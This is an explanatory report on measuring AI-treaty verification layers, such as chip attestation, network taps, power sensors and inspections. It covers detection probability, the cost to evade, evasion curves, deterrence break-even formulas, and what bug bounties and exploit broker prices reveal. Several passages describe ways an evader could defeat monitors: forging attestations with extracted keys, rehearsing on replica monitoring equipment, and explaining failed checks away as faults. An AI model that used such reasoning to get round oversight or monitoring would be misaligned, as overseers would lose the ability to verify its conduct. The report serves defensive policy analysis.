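# Cost to Evade and Detection Probability as Measures of AI Verification

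## What does it mean to measure a verification layer by the cost of evading it?

AI verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement on artificial intelligence keep to its terms. Most writers in the field have in mind a future agreement between the United States and China, and most of their proposals rely on hardware. Building one of the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can trace copied code or data.

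The terms could be mild or severe. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give examples in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND. Developers might have to test their largest models regularly for dangerous abilities, disclose how much computing power went into them, keep them out of certain military uses, or stop work on a model whose risks nobody can manage. Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes much further. As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters.

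Checks of this kind come in layers. A verification layer is one independent means of checking compliance, and Baker and colleagues describe six:

- security features built into AI chips, above all attestation, a signed statement by a chip about which software it is running;
- network taps, devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips;
- analog sensors, which measure such things as power draw, so that an analyst can compare a cluster's physical behaviour with the work its owner has declared;
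- whistleblower programmes, which give staff a safe way to report violations and a reason to do it;
- interviews with staff, whose stories may not fit together;
- national intelligence, meaning human sources, intercepted communications and hacking.

Most authors call the combination of taps and sensors workload monitoring. Baker and colleagues use "layer" only for a set of mechanisms that could, once complete, verify compliance on its own, and they class satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements. If "layer" means any independent check, then on-site inspection, satellite imagery and power grid monitoring are layers too.

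### Detection probability

Arms controllers usually want a layer's strength expressed as a detection probability, the chance that the layer, or a set of layers, reveals a given violation within a given time. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) works through a case simple enough to check by hand. An evader, a party trying to break the agreement undetected, splits one large training run over 131 hidden sites of 16 chips each. Sixteen is the most top-end chips (Nvidia H100s or their equivalent) that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, would leave unregistered. Each site is behind the electricity meter of a larger business, and roughly 235,000 places in the United States use enough power to host one.

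Inspectors now visit 2,649 possible hosts a year, chosen at random. After two years they have visited about 5,300, so any one hidden site has had a 2.3% chance of a visit. The chance that all 131 hidden sites escape a visit is 0.977 to the power of 131, or about 5%, so the detection probability is about 95%.

That figure assumes that every visit to a real site succeeds. If inspectors miss the chips half the time, the same number of visits gives about a 77% chance of detection. The evader can also make detection harder by placing small sites inside much larger hosts. When inspectors must allow for this, Parshall's estimate of the visits needed for a 95% chance rises to 6,748 a year.

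The definition needs a time limit because a late discovery can be worthless. In Gan's model of a pause, a country six months behind that cheats from the outset needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. If it starts cheating two years into the pause, it needs only 5.74 months, because both sides have kept accumulating chips. An inspection scheme that takes two years to detect cheating would be too late in both cases.

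### Why the number is hard to supply

Sampling theory makes detection probability fairly easy to calculate for random inspection, but it helps much less with a layer that an evader can attack. A chip signs its attestations with a private key stored inside it, and whoever extracts that key can sign anything. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in a MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that if a chip reports its own location, an evader who has extracted its key can fake that location. Until skilled people have tried to extract the key, a detection probability of, say, 70% for attestation would be somebody's confidence that no workable extraction method exists, not a frequency. If such a method does exist, it probably works on many chips of the same design, and sampling more attestations will not help.

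A track record would settle the matter, but hardly any exists. Baker and colleagues write that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies they describe, and Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of their approaches need years of research first. Most of the existing data come from targets that were not hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research institute Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. But Epoch AI looked for facilities large and visible enough to confirm from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten's own threshold for reliable satellite detection, 10 megawatts or about 10,000 H100s, also applies to undisguised sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with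 Satellite Imagery* noted that there was no public baseline assessment of satellite imagery and set out to provide one with two case studies, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates. Two cases can expose a false construction timeline, but they are too few to establish a detection rate.

Years without an alarm would not prove much either, because a successful evasion leaves no entry in the verifier's records. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between rival states, points out that an evader can also rehearse on a replica of the monitoring equipment. The evader can then use only the attacks that worked reliably in rehearsal.

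According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency's modelling standards for nuclear safeguards, by contrast, set a target detection probability of roughly 90% for significant diversions of material. This is not an observed success rate, but nuclear inspectors have decades of practice and can weigh the material they monitor.

### How proposals describe strength today

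Authors lack frequencies, so they describe detection probability in words. Baker and colleagues reason in terms of detection probability and mention 90% credence as a level that a verifier might find sufficient, but their comparison of the six layers contains no probabilities. They describe all three personnel-based layers as having "unclear effectiveness", because so much depends on how many accomplices the evader has and how loyal they are. They expect the layers that rely on chips, taps and sensors to "likely be circumventable" until research makes substantial progress.

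Harack, Trager and colleagues use a coarser scale in their Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, and apply it to whole agreements. Their answer to whether states could verify rules on computations in data centres is "no" today and "yes" after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the answer moves only from "very limited" to "limited". They also separate certainty from coverage. A flawless system on 80% of a country's hardware provides no evidence about the other 20%, and whether that is tolerable depends on the politics of the agreement.

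Other papers use even looser wording. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 mechanisms by an "informal assessment" of costs and benefits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a design for network taps, aims to make it "infeasible" to secretly send results out through the tapped wires. Some papers name the opponent instead. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, for example, assumes opponents are nation states with the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world.

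Such grades can guide research funding. They are not much use to a negotiator deciding whether a whistleblower programme of unclear effectiveness makes up for a chip feature that is likely circumventable, because the two grades have no common unit.

### Cost to break

A generation ago, software buyers had a similar problem. They could not tell a secure product from an insecure one, and makers competed on lists of security features that rivals soon copied. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring security in money, using the cost to break a system, defined as the "lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in it.

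In verification, cost to break is the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and use a way to defeat a protection, such as the secrecy of a chip's signing key. It is the lowest cost because an attacker will take the cheapest way in, however strong the other defences are. It is an expected cost, averaged over successes and failures, because a search for flaws may take a week or come to nothing. "Anyone" sets the benchmark at the most efficient attacker in the world, not the typical one. The cost includes both finding a flaw and turning it into an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw.

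Schechter credited the idea to cryptography. Cryptographers rate a cipher by what an adversary would have to spend to break it, using the best known techniques and the cheapest current equipment. If a cipher has 2ⁿ possible keys and each trial costs *c*, a brute-force attacker will on average search half the keys and spend 2ⁿ⁻¹ × *c*. Each extra bit of key length doubles that cost, and cryptographers can calculate it without mounting the attack. Commercial software has no such formula, because the expense lies in finding a mistake that its makers overlooked, so Schechter proposed bounding the cost by offering rewards for exploits.

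Knowing the cost of evasion lets us compare what an attacker would have to spend with what they would gain. In Schechter's example, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who is after money. A footnote adds the condition that the thief cannot spread the expense over ten or more thefts, since ten thefts of $100 would cover it.

For AI chips, that footnote may matter more than the example, because a large development cost can be small relative to the price of the hardware once it is spread over many chips. Suppose it costs $10 million to learn how to forge attestations on one model of chip, and the evader then applies the method to 10,000 chips. The development cost is $1,000 per chip, compared with the roughly $30,000 that Baker and colleagues estimate for an H100.

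Cost to evade is an appealing measure for an untested layer because it can be estimated before any treaty exists. Estimating a detection frequency requires evaders, some of whom the verifier must later find out about. Estimating the cost to break a device requires a copy of it and skilled people who are paid to attack it. As Schechter wrote, "Omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do," and those people need to be paid and have limited time.

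### Cost to evade

Schechter's thief may not care if the owner finds the safe open the next morning, but a state breaking an agreement it has signed has to carry out the prohibited work, perhaps for months, without being noticed. The verifier therefore needs to know the cost to evade, which is the least an evader must spend, including on concealment, to bring the chance of detection down to a stated level. Any cost figure must include that level, because an evader who accepts even odds of discovery may need to spend much less than one who will accept only a 5% risk.

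Disabling a verification mechanism can cost far less than evading it undetected, as network taps show. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* describes taps on the wires between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute hashes, short fingerprints of all the data that passes, and an auditor can later demand the original data behind any of them. Disabling a tap might take only a pair of pliers, but the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* observes that the evader has to make the monitoring hardware keep producing output plausible enough to survive audits with better software years later.

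Much of the evader's expense comes from running and hiding sites rather than from defeating devices. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs about one hands-on repair a year. A network of 131 sites would occupy at least one or two full-time technicians, before counting the electricians, internet providers and building staff who might wonder about an unusual installation. If a site runs only half the time so that its power use looks like an ordinary business's, the evader must double the number of chips or accept half the computation. For a network of tens of thousands of sites, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that no evader could guarantee that every technician would stay silent.

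The cost to evade attestation can also be lower than the cost to break it. An evader who never declares its chips has no attestations to forge. It must pay for diverted hardware, a willing host, extra cooling and secrecy, but these may together cost less than extracting a key. A high cost to break, taken alone, can therefore make a layer seem more expensive to evade than it is.

Some designers of verification systems expect an evader's need for secrecy to favour the verifier. In ordinary cybersecurity, the defender guards a secret and can lose it through one mistake. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that against an opponent who must stay hidden, the defender can keep adding layers of detection, and the evader has to get past them all. This reasoning is sound, but it assumes that someone will act on an alarm. A cosmic ray or a software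 fault can also cause a failed check, so an evader who can pass off its traces as malfunctions has less to fear from each added layer.

Schechter's arithmetic works because his thief wants $100 and can compare that with the cost of stealing it. Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine the evaders as governments with large budgets, seeking a lead in advanced AI, which has no market price. Is the cost of evading a layer a more reliable measure of its strength than a detection probability that nobody has observed? And how informative is that cost when a state is paying?

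## How are cost to evade and detection probability related?

A layer that catches a careless violation may miss a well-funded one, so its detection probability depends on how much the evader has spent on evasion. The evasion curve gives this probability, *q*(*c*), for any sum *c* spent. Detection probability and cost to evade can both be read from this curve.

### Drawing the curve

To draw the curve for a layer, an analyst has to specify the violation and the time limit, for example a training run of a certain size that inspectors must discover within 12 months. The analyst then lists the ways of hiding the violation, with the cost and chance of detection for each. *q*(*c*) is the lowest chance of detection among the methods that cost *c* or less. The curve can't rise as *c* grows, because an evader with more money can still use the cheaper methods.

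Nuclear analysts already collect data in a form that suits plotting an evasion curve. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States describes a method for rating the pathways a state might take to a nuclear weapon, such as diverting material from a known facility or building a secret one. Two of the method's six measures are proliferation cost and detection probability. An analyst could plot each pathway as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and detection probability on the vertical axis. The lower edge of the points would be an evasion curve.

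Detection probability is the height of that curve, *q*(*c*), at an assumed budget *c*. Parshall's 95% for two years of random visits, for example, applies to an evader who has paid to split a training run over 131 sites. An evader who also pays for space inside larger hosts is less likely to be detected. To find the cost to evade, we choose a tolerance, meaning the chance of detection that the evader will accept, and find the smallest budget at which *q*(*c*) does not exceed it. Neither measure therefore means much without the budget or tolerance it assumes.

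Leaving out the attacker's budget is an old mistake in security measurement. *A Unifying Theory of Security Metrics with Applications*, an IBM research report (Julisch, 2009), gives the example of counting virus alerts. The count changes with the number and skill of virus writers, even if the computer system stays the same. Using a fixed set of attackers in a laboratory makes the count repeatable, but a very insecure system can then score well because those attackers are weak. Similarly, a detection probability reported without the evader's budget can change when evaders' budgets change, even if the verification layer doesn't, and one measured against a poorly funded test team can make a weak layer look strong. The evasion curve avoids both problems because the layer determines the curve, and the evader's budget determines only the point on it.

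Researchers who attack machine learning systems routinely draw such curves. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of that field, calls them security evaluation curves. It recommends testing a learning algorithm against attacks of increasing strength, such as larger changes to the input or more corrupted training examples, and plotting how far its performance drops. The horizontal axis is attack strength rather than money, but the plot shows whether a defence weakens gradually or collapses at some point, which matters for treaties too.

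### Two invented layers

Suppose layer A is a chip feature with one flaw, which costs $50 million to find and use. Layer A detects 90% of violations before the evader has spent that money and 5% afterwards. Layer B is a random physical inspection that detects 40% of violations no matter how much the evader spends.

| Reading | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability, evader with $10 million | 90% | 40% |
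| Detection probability, evader with $1 billion | 5% | 40% |
| Cost to evade at a 50% tolerance | $50 million | $0 |
| Cost to evade at a 20% tolerance | $50 million | no finite cost |

Layer A is more than twice as likely as layer B to reveal a violation by an evader with a $10 million budget, but B is eight times as likely as A to reveal one by an evader with a $1 billion budget. Anyone who quotes a single detection probability for each layer is assuming a budget, perhaps without noticing, and that budget determines which layer looks better.

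Cost to evade has the same weakness with respect to the evader's tolerance for detection. An evader who will accept a 50% chance of detection can ignore B, because B's detection probability is only 40% to begin with. If the evader will accept no more than 20%, no amount of spending is enough. B therefore has no finite cost to evade at that tolerance, but reporting only this would be misleading because B misses three violations in five.

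A real inspection would not have a perfectly flat curve, because an evader can spend more on better hiding places. B stands for any layer where extra spending makes little difference to the detection probability within the relevant range of budgets.

### The economists' version

In economics, a production function relates the inputs of a process to its output. A security production function relates spending to security. The best known is from the Gordon–Loeb model, which is used to decide how much a firm should spend on cybersecurity. In the notation of *Investing in Cybersecurity*, *v* is the probability that attackers breach a set of information under current conditions, *L* is the loss if they do, and *z* is the firm's additional spending on protection. The function *s*(*z*, *v*) is the probability of a breach after that spending.

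Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, work with two standard forms of the function. One is

*s* = *v* / (α*z* + 1)ᵝ

where α and β describe how productive the spending is. The other is *v* raised to the power α*z* + 1. If *v* is 75% and both α and β are 1, the first form gives a breach probability of 25% after two units of spending. Ebel and Mitra mostly use the inverse, which they call the effort function. It starts from a target of 25% and returns the two units needed to reach it. This is the same pair of readings as before, with the defender paying to lower the chance of a breach where an evader would pay to lower the chance of detection.

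Applying the same form to an evader shows how a smoother curve would affect the two measures. Let *q*(*c*) be 0.9 / (1 + *c*/10), with *c* in millions of dollars. The cost to evade is then $8 million at a 50% tolerance, $35 million at 20% and $170 million at 5%, whereas for layer A it is $50 million at all three. A single cost figure therefore works well when detection probability drops sharply at one level of spending, but poorly when it falls gradually. Attestation probably has a sharp drop, since it fails when someone extracts a key. Hiding small sites among ordinary businesses probably produces a gradual decline, because each extra sum buys somewhat better cover.

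The shape also limits which of the economists' results carry over. Gordon and Loeb found that a firm should never spend more than 1/e (about 37%) of its expected loss on security. Ebel and Mitra note that later authors proved this for every log-convex breach function, meaning one where each further unit of spending removes the same or a smaller percentage of the remaining risk. An evader's spending against Layer A does not meet that condition, because the first $49 million does not reduce the chance of detection and the last $1 million removes nearly all of it.

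Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. Each attempt at a breach succeeds with probability *s*, so *y* independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ʸ, and the attacker pays for every attempt. In their illustration, a breach is worth ten times the cost of an attempt to both sides, and the attacker gives up once *s* is below about 9.5%. To lower *s* to that level from 75%, the defender has to spend 6.88 units, against a possible loss of 10. Under the one-sided Gordon–Loeb calculation with the same numbers, the defender would spend only about 1.7 units but face a higher total expected cost, about 8.6, because the attacker keeps trying.

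Their attacker also makes the greatest effort against a system of moderate strength, where each attempt has about a 24% chance of success, because easier targets need fewer attempts and harder ones aren't worth many. Attackers' spending is therefore a poor guide to how strong a protection is, since low spending could mean that the target is either very weak or nearly impossible to beat.

None of this provides the numbers needed to draw a real curve. Maryland Smith Research (2026), the research news service of the University of Maryland's business school, lists "extreme uncertainty in estimating breach probability" among the persistent problems in setting cybersecurity budgets. Firms face this uncertainty even though, unlike the verifiers of an AI agreement, they have many past breaches to learn from.

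### When does evasion pay?

Whether an evader will use any of the options on the curve depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Schechter and Smith worked this out for people who steal through computer networks in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* A thief's expected profit from one theft is the chance of success times the value of the loot, minus the chance of conviction times the fine. If the total profit from an exploit is less than the cost of finding and using it, a rational thief will not attempt the theft.

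The same reasoning works for an evader. Let *V* be the gain from an undetected violation, *S* the loss on discovery, *p* the detection probability and *C* the cost of evasion, which the evader pays either way. With probability 1 − *p* the evader gains *V*, and with probability *p* it loses *S*, so evasion pays when

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pS* > *C*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *V* − *p*(*V* + *S*) > *C*, and therefore

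*p* < (*V* − *C*) / (*V* + *S*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If *V* and *S* are both $100 million and *C* is $20 million, it is 80/200, or 40%. Evasion has a negative expected payoff against a layer with a higher detection probability. If *C* is as large as *V*, the break-even probability is zero and the verifier needs no chance of detection, as in Schechter's $1,000 example.

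The evader can choose how much to spend, however, so the verifier has to apply the test along the whole curve. Evasion pays if there is any level of spending *c* at which

*q*(*c*) < (*V* − *c*) / (*V* + *S*)

On a graph of the evasion curve, the right-hand side is a straight line that falls from *V*/(*V* + *S*) when the evader spends nothing to zero when the evader spends *V*. A layer deters the evader if its curve never falls below this line.

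Layers A and B deter different evaders. Suppose *V* and *S* are both $40 million. The line falls from 50% to zero at $40 million, where A's curve is still at 90%, so A deters. B's 40% is below the start of the line, so B doesn't deter an evader that spends nothing. Now suppose *V* is $100 million and *S* is $300 million. The line starts at 25%, so B deters at every budget. A fails because at $50 million its curve has dropped to 5%, while the line is at 12.5%. A deters only if the gain is not much more than $50 million or the loss on discovery is at least 19 times the gain. B deters any evader that would lose more than one and a half times what it hopes to gain, however large the gain.

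An evader won't necessarily choose the method with the lowest detection probability. Baker and colleagues approximate the strength of a verification regime by its weakest subgoal, reasoning that a rational evader will choose the route least likely to be discovered. They add in a footnote that high costs could change that choice. Suppose *V* is $1 billion and *S* is $500 million. A method with a 10% risk of detection that costs $700 million has an expected profit of $150 million, while one with a 30% risk that costs $50 million has an expected profit of $500 million.

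### What each term assumes

The break-even calculation assumes that an evader loses the whole gain, *V*, on discovery. That is reasonable if inspectors find a training run halfway through, but not if the run has ended and the evader has copies of the finished model. An evader who keeps everything has a break-even probability of (*V* − *C*)/*S*, which is 80% instead of 40% in the $100 million example. Arms control researchers handle this with a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, which models inspection as a game between inspector and inspected party, adds a "critical time" within which the inspector must detect the violation for the agreement to meet its aims.

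*S* depends on whether anyone responds. In Gan's model of a pause, a country that discovers a secret programme restarts its own only if the strategic position it would recover, weighted by the chance of surviving the race, is worth more than the added cost and danger. Otherwise it keeps waiting. In Gan's illustrative example, the two sides of this comparison are 1.2 and 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible, though not by a wide margin. If the country would rather wait, most of *S* disappears and the break-even probability rises.

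*p* has to be the chance of a finding that leads to consequences, which may be much lower than the chance of an alarm. If a layer raises an alarm for 60% of violations and the evader can explain away half of those alarms as faults, *p* is 30%.

The formula assumes that the evader pays all of *C* before learning the outcome, and that the whole cost falls on one violation. Schechter and Smith consider a thief who can reuse an exploit. If each theft brings in an expected $100,000 after fines, and each use has a 5% chance of exposing the exploit so that the maker can patch it, the exploit is worth $100,000 / 0.05, or $2 million. Doubling the chance of exposure halves that value. A higher chance of detection therefore lowers the exploit cost at which theft becomes unprofitable, which is another reason not to treat the two measures as independent.

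The formula also assumes that the evader is risk-neutral and would get nothing by complying. The second assumption is easy to drop by measuring *V* and *S* relative to the value of compliance. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 in arbitrary units, an unanswered breakout 3.2, and a contested race after discovery 1.0, so *V* is 0.7 and *S* is 1.5. The example has no separate cost of evasion, so the break-even probability is *V*/(*V* + *S*), or 0.7/2.2, which is about 32%. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) uses a similar threshold for a state deciding whether to attack a coalition that may or may not retaliate.

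With a detection probability of only 32%, 68% of attempted breakouts would succeed. Gan therefore distinguishes deterring breakouts from keeping the share that go undetected to a level the parties could tolerate. Holding that share to 20% would take about 4.2 times as much monitoring as deterrence does at the start of the pause, and in Gan's example neither country would agree to pay for more than about 1.7 times as much. A verifier who is confident about the other side's *V* and *S* can settle for deterrence, but one who is unsure of them has reason to want a higher detection probability than the formula gives, and may not be able to afford it.

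### The covert adversary

In cryptography, a covert adversary is an opponent who is willing to break any rule but cheats only when the risk of discovery is low enough. Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed the idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* for secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust each other compute a joint result without revealing their private data. Protocol designers had usually assumed that an opponent was either semi-honest or malicious. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, which is too optimistic an assumption for most purposes. A malicious party will do anything, and protocols that defended against it were very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell thought that parties in many business, political and diplomatic settings behave like covert adversaries.

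They guarantee that the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, which they call the deterrence factor. In one of their protocols, a party prepares several encrypted copies of the computation, and the other party opens all but one at random to check them. A cheater who tampers with a single copy escapes that check only if that copy is the one left unopened. With three copies and a second safeguard of matching size, ε is 1/2, and with ten it is about 9/10. This works like random inspection and is far more efficient than making cheating impossible.

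Aumann and Lindell expect a covert adversary to weigh the risk of discovery against the benefit of cheating, so they let the designer choose ε to suit the circumstances. They also give separate definitions for a cheater who keeps the stolen information after discovery and one who gets nothing, remarking that bank robbery would be harder to deter if caught robbers could keep the money. *V* also depends on an assumption about whether a caught cheater keeps the gain.

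*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, designs network taps and random audits for AI data centres around this kind of covert attacker. It also warns of evaders rehearsing their attacks on replica equipment. Like MIRI's work on side channels, the design relies on the evader's need for secrecy. A covert attacker fails if it is exposed even once, so the verifier can leave some violations physically possible as long as the risk of discovery outweighs the gain.

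The arithmetic behind this is Ebel and Mitra's with the sides exchanged. An attacker who makes 180 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about an 84% chance of getting in at least once. An evader who runs a prohibited workload for 180 days, with an independent 1% chance of discovery each day, has the same chance of being discovered. Repetition helps the side that needs only one success, which under an agreement is the verifier. However, this result depends heavily on the daily chances being independent. If the evader has an exploit that fools the monitor on the first day, it will probably fool it on the other 179, and the chance of discovery could fall from 84% to almost zero.

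Cankaya's condition for deterrence is that the probability of detection times the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If the expected gain is (1 − *p*)*V*, the condition becomes *p* > *V*/(*V* + *S*), which is the break-even formula with *C* set to zero. Treating evasion as free is cautious, because any real cost would lower the detection probability that the verifier needs. But the verifier still needs the evasion curve to know *p* for an evader who has spent its money well.

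The condition also explains why proof of cheating can be as useful as more frequent checks. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, an honest party that detects cheating cannot convince anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a follow-up, adds a certificate of cheating that the honest party can publish and nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. It argues that public humiliation or legal penalties make *S* so large that even a small deterrence factor is enough. For a gain of $100 million and no evasion cost, raising *S* from $100 million to $900 million lowers the break-even probability from 50% to 10%. Cankaya's draft has no such certificate and leaves the procedure for deciding between malice and malfunction to be negotiated, so nobody can say how large *S* is until the parties agree on a procedure.

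A covert evader therefore cannot decide whether to evade from *C* alone. Without *p* and *S*, the condition for evasion reduces to *V* > *C*, which holds only for an evader who does not care about being caught. *C* itself depends on how much risk of detection the evader will tolerate, which for a covert evader depends on *V* and *S*. Layer B shows the problem most clearly. An evader can accept B's 40% risk without spending anything, so B would look worthless if we compared only *V* with *C*. Yet B deters every evader whose loss on discovery is more than one and a half times its gain.

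## What do exploit prices and bug bounties reveal about the cost of an attack?

Nobody openly sells a way to forge an AI chip's attestations, so a verifier estimating *C* has to start from the prices of other attacks. Makers set some of these prices through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws so that the makers can fix them. Exploit brokers set others by buying exploits to resell, mostly to governments, which want the flaws to stay unfixed. Brokers pay most for zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the maker.

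### A ceiling and a floor

Schechter defined the cost to break and also described how to use rewards to bound it. Suppose a firm offers $50,000 for the first working exploit against a product, and someone claims the reward. A criminal could have bought the exploit from the same person at the same price, so the cost to break is at most $50,000. It is probably less, since the finder presumably made a profit.

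A lower bound on the cost of an attack takes longer to establish. The maker offers $50,000 for every distinct flaw in its own product, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. Anyone who thought they could find another flaw for less than $50,000 would have done so, and reported it rather than sell it to a criminal who offered less. Once the reports stop, the maker can claim that breaking the product costs at least $50,000. Schechter's example was the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys used in its encryption.

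Schechter suggested that a product's maker start the reward low and raise it, because a maker that starts too high will overpay for a long list of easy flaws. The tester with the lowest costs would like to wait for a bigger reward, but can't for long, because a rival will claim the reward as soon as it covers the rival's costs. If the cheapest tester can break the product for $40,000 and the next cheapest for $60,000, someone will claim the reward when it is between those amounts.

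The ceiling is the more reliable bound, but a lucky find can make it too low. Cost to break is an expected cost, while a claimed reward reflects only a successful search. If 50 teams each spend $40,000 looking for a flaw and one finds it, they have spent $2 million in total on something that sells for $50,000. An attacker starting from scratch should budget for closer to $2 million. Some finders barely search at all. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) distinguish professional researchers from incidental ones, who come across flaws while using Google's products for other reasons, and they think most researchers are incidental.

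A claimed reward may also buy less than an evader needs. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024), Dowd, who founded the exploit company Azimuth Security, explained that published exploits often work on the two phones on the researcher's desk, but that making one work more than 95% of the time on many kinds of device is often most of the labour. An evader who has to fool a monitor for months without a suspicious crash needs that reliability. A claimed bounty therefore puts a ceiling on the cost of breaking a device once, and the cost to evade may be well above it.

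### Would a state sell?

Schechter's floor holds only if whoever finds a flaw would rather claim the reward than use the flaw. A freelance researcher usually would, but a state that has found a way past an AI verification device almost certainly would not. If the state expects to gain $1 billion from an undetected violation, it will not give up its method for a $5 million reward, and it may not want the other side to learn that a method exists.

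Schechter considered testers who sell the same exploit cheaply to several buyers. Any of those buyers could then report the flaw to the maker and collect the larger reward, if the maker accepts anonymous reports. But this risk applies only to exploits that circulate. A state whose own staff found the flaw never has to show it to anyone who might resell it.

Intelligence agencies are reluctant to share exploits even within their own governments. According to an article in Lawfare, the US National Security Agency has its own exploit developers and weighs each use against the risk of discovery. The agency does not want to share exploits with other agencies that might, in its view, risk them on less important short-term operations. According to Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, the security expert Dan Geer proposed in 2014 that the United States buy the world's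 vulnerabilities by offering ten times any competing bid, and then publish them all. That might expose exploits that are for sale, but it would not affect those that never reach the market.

Three other assumptions behind the floor look weak for verification hardware:

- Researchers must be able to pay for the search. A $1 million project with a 50% chance of winning a $5 million reward is a good bet on average, but few freelancers could afford to lose it.
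- Researchers must have the device. Anyone can buy a phone, but a treaty monitor might exist only inside guarded data centres.
- The maker must repair each reported flaw before the floor applies. It can send an update for a software flaw, but a flaw in the silicon stays in every chip already installed.

### What happened when Google paid more

A floor also depends on how hard people look for flaws, and Google has tested how larger rewards affect that effort. In July 2024 it raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive domains, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards in the programme had hardly changed since 2013. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 distinct flaws reported by 487 researchers.

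Reports of all kinds rose by 37%, from about 35 to 48 a month, though the tests for a causal effect were inconclusive. Tier 0 reports rose by three a month. Based on the shares that Wang and colleagues give, Google had been receiving about one every three months before the change, so the increase was roughly tenfold. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant change in reports of any type of flaw in two other Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same.

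Wang and colleagues express the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in the average reward that Google paid. For Tier 0 it was 7.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 32.4. The interval is wide because there were few Tier 0 reports to begin with. Across all tiers, the elasticity was only 0.24 for flaws that reviewers rated high or critical in severity. Wang and colleagues also warn that events outside Google could have affected the results. They ended the main study in December 2024 partly because AI tools were about to change how people find bugs.

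Google received almost no reports of flaws in its most sensitive systems before July 2024 because few people thought such flaws worth hunting for at the price then offered, not because the systems were almost free of them. This agrees with Schechter's reasoning that a lack of reports at one reward does not show whether a reward three times as high would also go unclaimed. The point is easy to forget when a maker boasts of an unclaimed bounty.

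The advertised maximum also overstates the floor, because a researcher deciding whether to spend three months on a search will consider the likely payment. Google's average payment per flaw in this programme rose from $1,507 to $4,175 after the change. Even for reports that reviewers marked as exceptional, the average rose only from $5,064 to $13,017.

After the rewards increased, the number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and experienced researchers shifted their attention to Tier 0. If bounties for verification devices work the same way, their value depends on whether a few very good researchers have taken them up, and the maker may not know whether they have.

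### What brokers offer

Brokers compete for the exploits that their government customers want, so their prices might seem a better guide to what a state would pay. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collects public price lists as of early 2026, including that of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. TrendAI, a security company, also runs Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack fully updated products for cash and the makers can then fix the flaws. The table compares the brokers' prices with Pwn2Own's prizes.

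| Target | Crowdfense offer | Pwn2Own prize |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the user | $5–7 million | $250,000 (any leading phone) |
| Escape from a hypervisor | $500,000 | $150,000–250,000 |
| Full control of Windows from a limited account | $100,000 | $30,000–90,000 |
| The same for Linux | $100,000 | not listed |
| Cisco or Fortinet firewall | $100,000 | not in the contest |
| Home router | $50,000 | $3,000–25,000 |

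A hypervisor is the software that keeps several virtual computers apart on one machine. The Windows and Linux rows mostly concern the kernel, the core of an operating system. These entries are the most relevant to AI verification, because monitoring software that shares a server with the workload it watches would rely on a hypervisor or kernel to stop the workload from interfering. Crowdfense's offers for these exploits are between one-seventieth and one-fourteenth of its top offer for an iPhone exploit. A network tap is a specialised box in the path of the data, so it may be more comparable to a firewall, for which an exploit is listed at $100,000.

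TrendAI thinks that firewall exploits are underpriced, since attackers have used a single one against hundreds of victims. They may instead be cheap because they are easy to find. An exploit's price falls somewhere between what it cost the seller and what it is worth to the buyer, and competition among sellers pushes the price towards the seller's cost. A low price is therefore fairly good evidence that an attack is cheap, while a high price may reflect difficulty, demand or both. Schneier on Security interprets rising prices as a sign of both difficulty and demand.

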